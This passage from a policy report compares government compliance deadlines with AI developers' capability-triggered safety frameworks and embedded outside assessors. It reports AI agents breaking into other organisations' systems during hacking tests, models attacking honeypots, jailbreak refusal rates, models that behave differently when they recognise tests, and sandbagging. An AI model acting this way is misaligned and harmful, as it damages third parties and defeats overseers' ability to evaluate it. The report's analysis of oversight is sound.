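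The delay hurts the people these systems judge, such as students and job applicants, who must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. It also favored companies that had put off preparing. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, and the law firm Garrigues said it was published "at the very last minute". Companies that had prepared on time had already spent the money, and next time they may reasonably wait to see whether the EU keeps its deadline.

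The missing standards also don't explain why everything had to wait. Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. Companies with other stand-alone systems check their own compliance, and they don't need a European standard to keep logs or put a trained person in charge of a system. The EU could have started those duties in August 2026 and reasonably postponed only the ones that depend on technical measurements.

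Some critics object more to the rules than to their timing. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and had only given Brussels more time. People who want stricter rules could agree with her on that last point, because setting a later date doesn't get the standards written.

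### Systems that escape the new dates

The delay matters more because, under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, so later units of the same design are exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.

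Suppose a company starts selling a résumé-screening tool to private employers in November 2027. It can keep selling that design for years without meeting the high-risk rules, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. Each month of delay exempts more products, and companies have a reason to rush releases before the deadline. Most AI products are updated often, so the exemption's effect depends on which updates regulators count as significant changes.

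Companies can also decide that a system in a sensitive area isn't high-risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. They still have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The registration must name the legal exception the company relies on, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to summarize briefly why it applies. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a researcher or journalist who looks up the system will see only which exception the company claims. US agencies' experience with a similar choice suggests that removing the summary was a mistake.

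### Minimum practices for US agencies

OMB set its first deadline for agencies' own AI in memo M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under President Biden. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply minimum practices to AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. They could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year.

On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration replaced that memo with M-25-21. The new memo merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one called "high-impact", as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, and gave agencies 365 days to comply. The requirements had changed only moderately, but the new deadline was 16 months after the old one.

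A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, and monitor it for harm. The agency must also train the staff who use the system, have a fail-safe, and give people a way to appeal decisions and send feedback.

The memo left agencies some ways to keep using a system that didn't meet its required practices. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system if following it would, for instance, create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency had to report the waiver to OMB and the public. Small, short pilots were exempt. An agency could also conclude that a use wasn't high-impact, even if it was on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses.

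### What agencies reported after the deadline

FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives some of the results.

| Agency | Position shortly after April 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices in place; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
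| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one use as not high-impact; had not finished the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
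| Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services | No public update |

The deadline made some agencies act. Veterans Affairs had 90 systems to document, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But the inventories are self-reported, and a completed field doesn't show how good the testing was.

An agency can also relabel a use without gaming the rules. The Department of Energy's two relabeled uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and an office assistant may well not be the principal basis for any important decision or action.

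Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department had labeled not high-impact and that presumably didn't need a waiver. The low number isn't necessarily good news, because relabeling a system is easier than waiving a rule for it. Relabeling removes the requirement to follow every practice at once, without the attention that a waiver draws to the single practice it covers.

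### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a photograph of their face, though it had not finished the impact assessment. After the April deadline, the app was still in use and DHS had published nothing about its compliance. Two government shutdowns had disrupted the department's work, which explains some of the delay.

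DHS finally updated its inventory in July and filled in most of the missing fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes other changes that were odd. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travelers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had supplied. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard fields as well, although the tool had been operating since September 2025, which is long for a trial.

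DHS also retired some high-impact tools. One, in use since 2019, scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending. DHS didn't explain why the tool was retired, but if the OMB deadline prompted ICE to give it up, that may be the memo's most important effect at the department.

In September a new DHS policy gave the department's chief AI officer the power to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes a civil liberties lawyer, Tom Bowman, who objected that the waivers need no independent review and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so they shouldn't override OMB's memo, but the official who wants a waiver will usually be the one who judges whether it is consistent.

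### What auditors found

Inspectors general have begun to check what agencies reported. At the IRS, auditors looked for testing documents on five high-impact AI uses and found them for only one. IRS managers said they had checked the data for their AI systems but had not prioritized documenting the checks. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

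The IRS may be telling the truth about the checks. Much of the paperwork in CMMC added little security, and good engineers sometimes run tests without writing them up. But an auditor can't tell an undocumented test from one that never happened, and neither can the next employee who maintains the system.

In April, the Small Business Administration (SBA) identified no high-impact uses. In September, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had not convened its AI governance board. The SBA had also left a fraud-detection pilot with the data company Palantir out of its inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact because the model could flag people's pandemic loans as fraudulent. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that SBA managers disagreed.

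The SBA reached the top logging tier in 2023, but it published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk, even though the law required one every year.

The disagreement over the Palantir pilot could come up at any agency, because "principal basis" is open to interpretation. In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact, including tools that help evaluate individual applicants. It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic and then adopts the result, the official has supplied the real basis for the decision. OPM wanted to encourage agencies it considered too cautious.

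That is sensible when the official actually does the review. But suppose a tool summarizes and ranks 400 applications and a manager reads only the top 20. The AI's ranking was the main reason the other 380 people didn't get the job, and nobody checked it. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reported that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but worried that such tools could influence hiring without the minimum practices.

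OMB's deadline was clear, but agencies decided which systems it covered. OMB could have asked inspectors general to review a sample of the uses that agencies had relabeled, or required agencies to publish a reason for each change. Giving a reason can't be very difficult, since DHS explained why it downgraded one of its uses, a visa database.

### California and New York

The two main state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to far fewer organizations because they concern "frontier" developers, which train the largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

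| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers above the same thresholds |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
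| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In California, developers that train models of this size but earn less revenue still have to report incidents and publish some information about their models.

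A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. The developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and California bars false or misleading statements about its compliance. The developer also sends the state summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, which the public wouldn't otherwise know about.

Neither law provides for regular outside verification. An early draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. It would have been a true phased mandate, giving an auditing profession four years to develop. Without it, SB 53 doesn't get stricter after it takes effect.

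Enforcement therefore resembles enforcement of defense contractors' scores, since the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its published promises but will seldom know that it has. California protects employees who report serious dangers but doesn't offer them a share of the penalty, unlike the False Claims Act, which offered one to the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case. The penalties are also small for companies this size, since one million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company with the main duties.

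These laws may also encourage vague promises. A developer breaks the law if it skips a test it committed to run before every release, but it is much harder to catch one breaking a promise of "appropriate testing." Publishing the frameworks helps because researchers and customers can compare them and criticize the vague ones, which they could never do with contractors' security plans. The incident reports are probably the more valuable part of both laws because they cover events rather than intentions, but they still depend on companies noticing incidents and deciding that they qualify.

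### Section 1513 and the CMMC suspension

Congress has also required the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The requirement is in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The framework must cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI, and it must protect training data, source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to develop it.

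The framework has to address insider threats, theft and tampering, such as an attacker slipping false examples into training data. It should be strictest for highly capable systems, which foreign governments would most want to steal. Congress told the department to build on its existing cybersecurity frameworks, such as CMMC, and wanted the new framework written into contracts. But the section's only firm date, June 16, 2026, was for a progress report to Congress, so contractors have no statutory deadline to comply.

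Less than a month after that date, the department suspended the second phase of CMMC. The suspension doesn't repeal section 1513, but it leaves much less of CMMC for the AI rules to build on. If the department attached the AI rules to CMMC as it now operates, AI companies would assess themselves against at most the 110 requirements of Level 2. Level 3, which has tougher requirements and government assessors, would be a better starting point for protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service, but the department has suspended it too.

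Even a fully working CMMC wouldn't have been enough to protect AI models, because its higher levels apply to contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the weights of a commercial model usually aren't CUI. A company could properly protect every sensitive military document and still keep its most valuable model on a poorly guarded server. The department will need to define separately which AI assets require protection, and its trouble marking CUI suggests this could take a while.

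The shortage of assessors is a weaker reason to delay AI rules. Thousands of companies may sell the department products that contain some AI, but only a handful develop the most capable models. The department's own assessors could inspect those developers first, without waiting for its task force to decide what to do about the machine shops.

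## AI safeguards triggered by model capability

Nobody knows in advance when an AI model will become able to do a particular kind of harm, so a fixed date is a poor trigger for safeguards against it. The leading AI companies have instead written safety frameworks that trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. In August 2026 OpenAI held back parts of a model's development under its framework, then released the model about four weeks later. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether its models have met them. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026, after admitting that it was getting harder to show that its models were below the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices, on quite different terms.

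### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Twelve companies had safety policies for advanced AI models when METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Only eight included conditions for halting development.

A capability threshold starts as a description of a dangerous ability. The company then needs safe tests that stand in for the dangerous task. If the results suggest that a model may have the ability, the company has to strengthen its safeguards before the next step, which can be release or further training.

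A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because the testers failed to elicit it. In a 2024 entry in its public log of framework changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. A careful company therefore acts once it can't rule out the ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

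### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

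On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent that takes actions by itself.

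OpenAI already had another reason to slow down. Agents based on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The incident and the threshold overlapped so closely that it is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused.

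More testing settled the question of Astra's ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

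The safeguards had to deal with criminals misusing the model and with the model attacking something on its own. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each try were independent, an attacker with eight tries would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the refusals. OpenAI is therefore relying heavily on its other layers, such as software that screens conversations and blocks suspicious ones.

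OpenAI tested whether the model would attack something on its own by setting up honeypots, tempting targets that a model could break into instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of training and internal use. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent.

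On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organizations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The weakness is that OpenAI worked out many of the requirements while trying to meet them, whereas defense contractors knew their 110 requirements in advance. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The framework had only a general standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company in that position can be tempted to set requirements it already meets. There is no evidence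 that OpenAI did this, but outsiders have no earlier, detailed standard to compare the result with.

### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The OpenAI column describes the 2025 version, which the company promised in August 2026 to revise. The approval rule for Google DeepMind comes from a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

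| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for several dangers, plus "Tracked Capability Levels" for some |
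| Safeguards | The company's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | A safety case, meaning a documented argument that the model is safe enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | An internal governance body |
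| If safeguards aren't ready | A promise to delay in two situations; otherwise the company's choice | No release at High; at Critical, no development without adequate safeguards | No broad release |

"Misaligned" AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, the ability that slowed Astra.

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard but calls the new governance section thin. Anthropic's most unusual check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

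Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. It promises to hold such a model back if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong safety case, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

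### Commitments that changed

Anthropic's commitments were firmer before February 2026. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it said it couldn't follow unilaterally. It argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

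GovAI, a research organization, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is fair, but the public still lost a commitment. OpenAI's pause in August is also slight evidence against Anthropic's reasoning. It came days after Anthropic defended its safeguards as strong enough for it to keep up its pace, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company can evidently pause for a few weeks while its main rival keeps going, though pausing for a year would be much harder.

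The threshold for automated research has changed the most. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a lower one, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this level, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold from its rewritten policy. A new one, for misaligned AI in a position to sabotage important work, covers much of the same danger, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports on its more capable models, but it dropped the old threshold just as it was becoming harder to tell whether a model had reached it.

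A model crosses the remaining threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling is a high bar because it means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July. Under the July wording, AI doesn't meet the second test if it merely keeps progress steady. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace because the easy improvements had run out, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would account for half of all progress without meeting the test. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration and that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". That explanation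 is reasonable, but both of the company's promises to delay depend on this threshold. So does its only automatic requirement for outside review of a risk report, which applies if the public version is also heavily redacted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had led some people in the field to call for regulation.

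In an earlier change, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of people its "ASL-3" safeguards had to stop. It first applied those safeguards to a model eight days later. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it. That is probably true, but the company could have made the same argument a year earlier, when the timing would have looked less convenient.

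OpenAI also narrowed its framework in 2025 by removing the risk of AI persuasion, which it said it would handle through its rules for model behavior and its limits on political campaigning.

Other changes tightened the rules. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol, and it has added an alignment test that Astra-type models must pass before staff can use them. OpenAI acted after its agents broke into another company, so an incident may have done more to tighten the rules than any threshold.

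### Tests that models recognize

OpenAI now requires an alignment test before staff use an Astra-type model, to check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use, which isn't a safe assumption. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen.

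A model might misbehave in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 2 percent of tests, and the developer will think it is five times safer than it is. If the next version recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent, which will look like a fourfold improvement even though the model's behavior in real use hasn't changed.

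The same problem can affect tests of ability, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly and stay below a threshold. Researchers call this sandbagging.

A model might recognize a test and still behave as it would have anyway. But the possibility that recognition changes its behavior makes Astra's honeypot result harder to interpret. The model's perfect record could mean that it wouldn't attack those targets or that it recognized them as bait, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include a figure for how often it recognized them.

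Developers can make tests more realistic, study what models do in ordinary work, or examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has noticed a test. Outsiders can do little of this with a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo itself wants access to models during development, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

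### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started work. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

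METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it can't reveal what it had to remove.

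These terms are good, and much better than those of FedRAMP's assessors, who shared their doubts about Microsoft's service privately. It isn't publicly clear whether METR was paid for the work, but it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on a fee from Anthropic.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison in September. He argued that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and shares a building with some of their employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. His best point is that bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The embarrassment of ending it gives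 METR some protection, but not the power to stop a release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organizations. The table combines the terms from Apollo Research, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

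| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
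| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

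Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing and the public may never hear about similar problems. But Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

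Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies a White House accord that OpenAI signed but falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. That seems right, since the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

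*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. But as with the Navy's purple teams, readers will need to know whether a report describes the system before or after OpenAI fixed it.

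## How the mandates failed, and how far AI resembles them

The cybersecurity mandates kept failing in the same seven ways, mostly because the organizations under scrutiny had too much control over the evidence. AI developers have at least as much control over theirs. A shortage of assessors should be easier to fix for AI than it was for defense contractors, because so few companies build the most capable models. But most of the other differences make the cybersecurity lessons more worrying for AI, especially the fact that some models can detect when they are being tested.

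### The mandates compared

| Mandate | Main source of evidence | What went wrong | What went right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian zero trust | Agencies | Outsiders couldn't check the completion figures | Most large agencies wrote complete plans |
| Event logging | Agencies | 20 of 23 large agencies missed the top tier | Clear definitions, and public results for each agency |
| Defense zero trust | Military services and defense agencies | No public count of who has reached the target | Testers attacked a working system |
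| FedRAMP | Cloud companies and the assessors they hired | Approval of a service that reviewers couldn't fully assess | Agencies could share one review |
| Contractors' scores | Contractors | False and outdated scores | Whistleblowers exposed some of them |
| Software attestation | Suppliers | OMB withdrew it without testing whether it worked | One statement covered the whole government |
| CMMC outside certification | Assessors hired by contractors | Suspended before its main phase began | About 2,000 companies got certified anyway |
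| Patching directive | Agencies, CISA's tools and outside scans | Agencies missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws | Agencies fixed listed flaws faster than other organizations |

The patching directive has the best evidence of a benefit of any of the mandates, and it is also the easiest for outsiders to check. This may mean that outside checks help a mandate work, but no scanner could have checked compliance with a directive on staff training, however well CISA had written it.

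### Seven recurring failures

Organizations can end up pursuing a score instead of the goal it is meant to measure. The defense contractor MORSECORP left its false score on file for 11 months after a consultant told it the real one. Contracting officers needed to see a score, and hardly anyone checked whether it was right. The patching directive had less of this problem, because the simplest way for an agency to improve its record on a flaw was usually to fix it.

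Some mandates allowed a plan in place of a safeguard. The Defense Department did this most openly in 2017, when contractors could meet the deadline for 110 requirements by writing down when they expected to meet them. Plans do the most harm when they have no minimum standard and no end date. CMMC's rules for plans were better because they included a minimum score and a 180-day limit.

Organizations could also influence what the check covered. Many agencies blocked the internet addresses that CISA scans from, though it isn't clear why. The best-documented examples come from the government's own use of AI, where agencies relabeled systems as lower-risk or left them off the list of systems. But large defense contractors widened the scope under CMMC by demanding Level 2 from suppliers that had no sensitive information. An organization has a reason to narrow the scope when it bears the cost and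 to widen it when someone else does.

Under FedRAMP and CMMC, the company chose and paid its assessor. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the firms Microsoft hired for GCC High shared their doubts only in private. Accounting has the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have put both fees at risk. Still, a paid assessor can be compromised and be much better than none. The Cyber AB found that the assessors it hired were more thorough than its own staff.

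CMMC is the clearest case of a deadline arriving before there was enough capacity to check compliance. In *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?*, Summit 7, which sells compliance services, calls the shortage a myth and says there were enough assessors in April 2026 for roughly 255 teams. If the department's estimate of 10,942 assessments a year was right, each team would have had to do 43, or one every six working days. That looks like a shortage unless demand was much lower than the department expected. CISA avoided this problem in its patching directive by using software to check much of the work, since software can cover a hundred agencies for little more than it costs to cover ten.

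Requirements also go out of date. The federal rules for cloud services hadn't kept up with the danger of stolen signing keys. But old requirements can still be useful. CISA's visits to important federal systems kept finding poor patching, a well-known problem that didn't take a new standard to identify.

Finally, high costs can lead the government to waive or suspend a requirement, as it did with CMMC's outside assessments. Two months after the suspension, Davies acknowledged that the department still had to work out how contractors would prove they were following federal policy, Harper reported. The government can instead respond to a backlash over cost by easing the requirement, as it did with the event logging mandate. After agencies complained about storing huge amounts of data, OMB reduced the storage requirement and set new deadlines.

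### Theories that predict these failures

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose that before 2020, contractors that kept a careful count of their missing controls also tended to have safer networks. Once the Defense Department required a score to win contracts, careless companies had to produce one too, so having a score became a much weaker sign of a safe network.

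The psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with corruption. Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people face to distort it, and the more the number distorts the work it was supposed to measure. For example, when police departments were under pressure to solve more crimes, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed. The confessions improved the police's record, but they led the courts to punish a prolific burglar less than an occasional one.

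The Cyber AB's risk assessments, which included keywords for assessors to find, fit Campbell's law well. So does the agencies' relative honesty about logging. Seventeen of 23 agencies admitted to being at the lowest tier, and an agency lost little by admitting it, whereas a contractor with a low score could lose business. Regulators therefore face a dilemma, because attaching consequences to a measure makes it more influential but less reliable.

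In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organization's systems for controlling its work and spend much less time on the work itself. The organization responds by producing records that are easy to audit. Sometimes the records have little effect on the work, and sometimes producing them takes over the work. The Defense Department's early checks on contractors fit Power's description closely, since officials confirmed that a security plan existed without assessing whether the company met the requirements.

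Power's theory fits simulated attacks less well, because the testers deal directly with the system. But the Navy published its Flank Speed test results as a count of completed activities, which is the kind of record Power described.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American companies responded to laws against employment discrimination. The laws were vague, so companies created diversity policies and complaint procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, so companies had in effect helped to write the law. Hetzler, in a review of Edelman's *Working Law*, quotes her description of the programs as "little more than cosmetic compliance".

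*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, identifies three factors that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the rules. The cybersecurity mandates usually lacked clear outcome measures and had consultants and vendors as intermediaries. Ambiguity was less of a factor. A company can argue about what some of the 110 controls mean, but it can't plausibly claim that a password alone is multifactor login.

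Edelman's theory may fit AI better than cybersecurity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, so a company's idea of adequate testing becomes part of what the state can enforce. If most developers adopt similar frameworks, regulators may come to treat those frameworks as the definition of safe development.

*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) qualifies Edelman's theory by noting that company-made compliance systems aren't always a sham. A safety officer hired mainly to satisfy a regulator may turn out to be good at the job.

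### Where AI is similar

Serious problems can go unnoticed in both fields. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet during hacking tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic didn't notice at first. An AI company can therefore report no incidents in good faith and be wrong, as can a federal agency with an undetected intruder.

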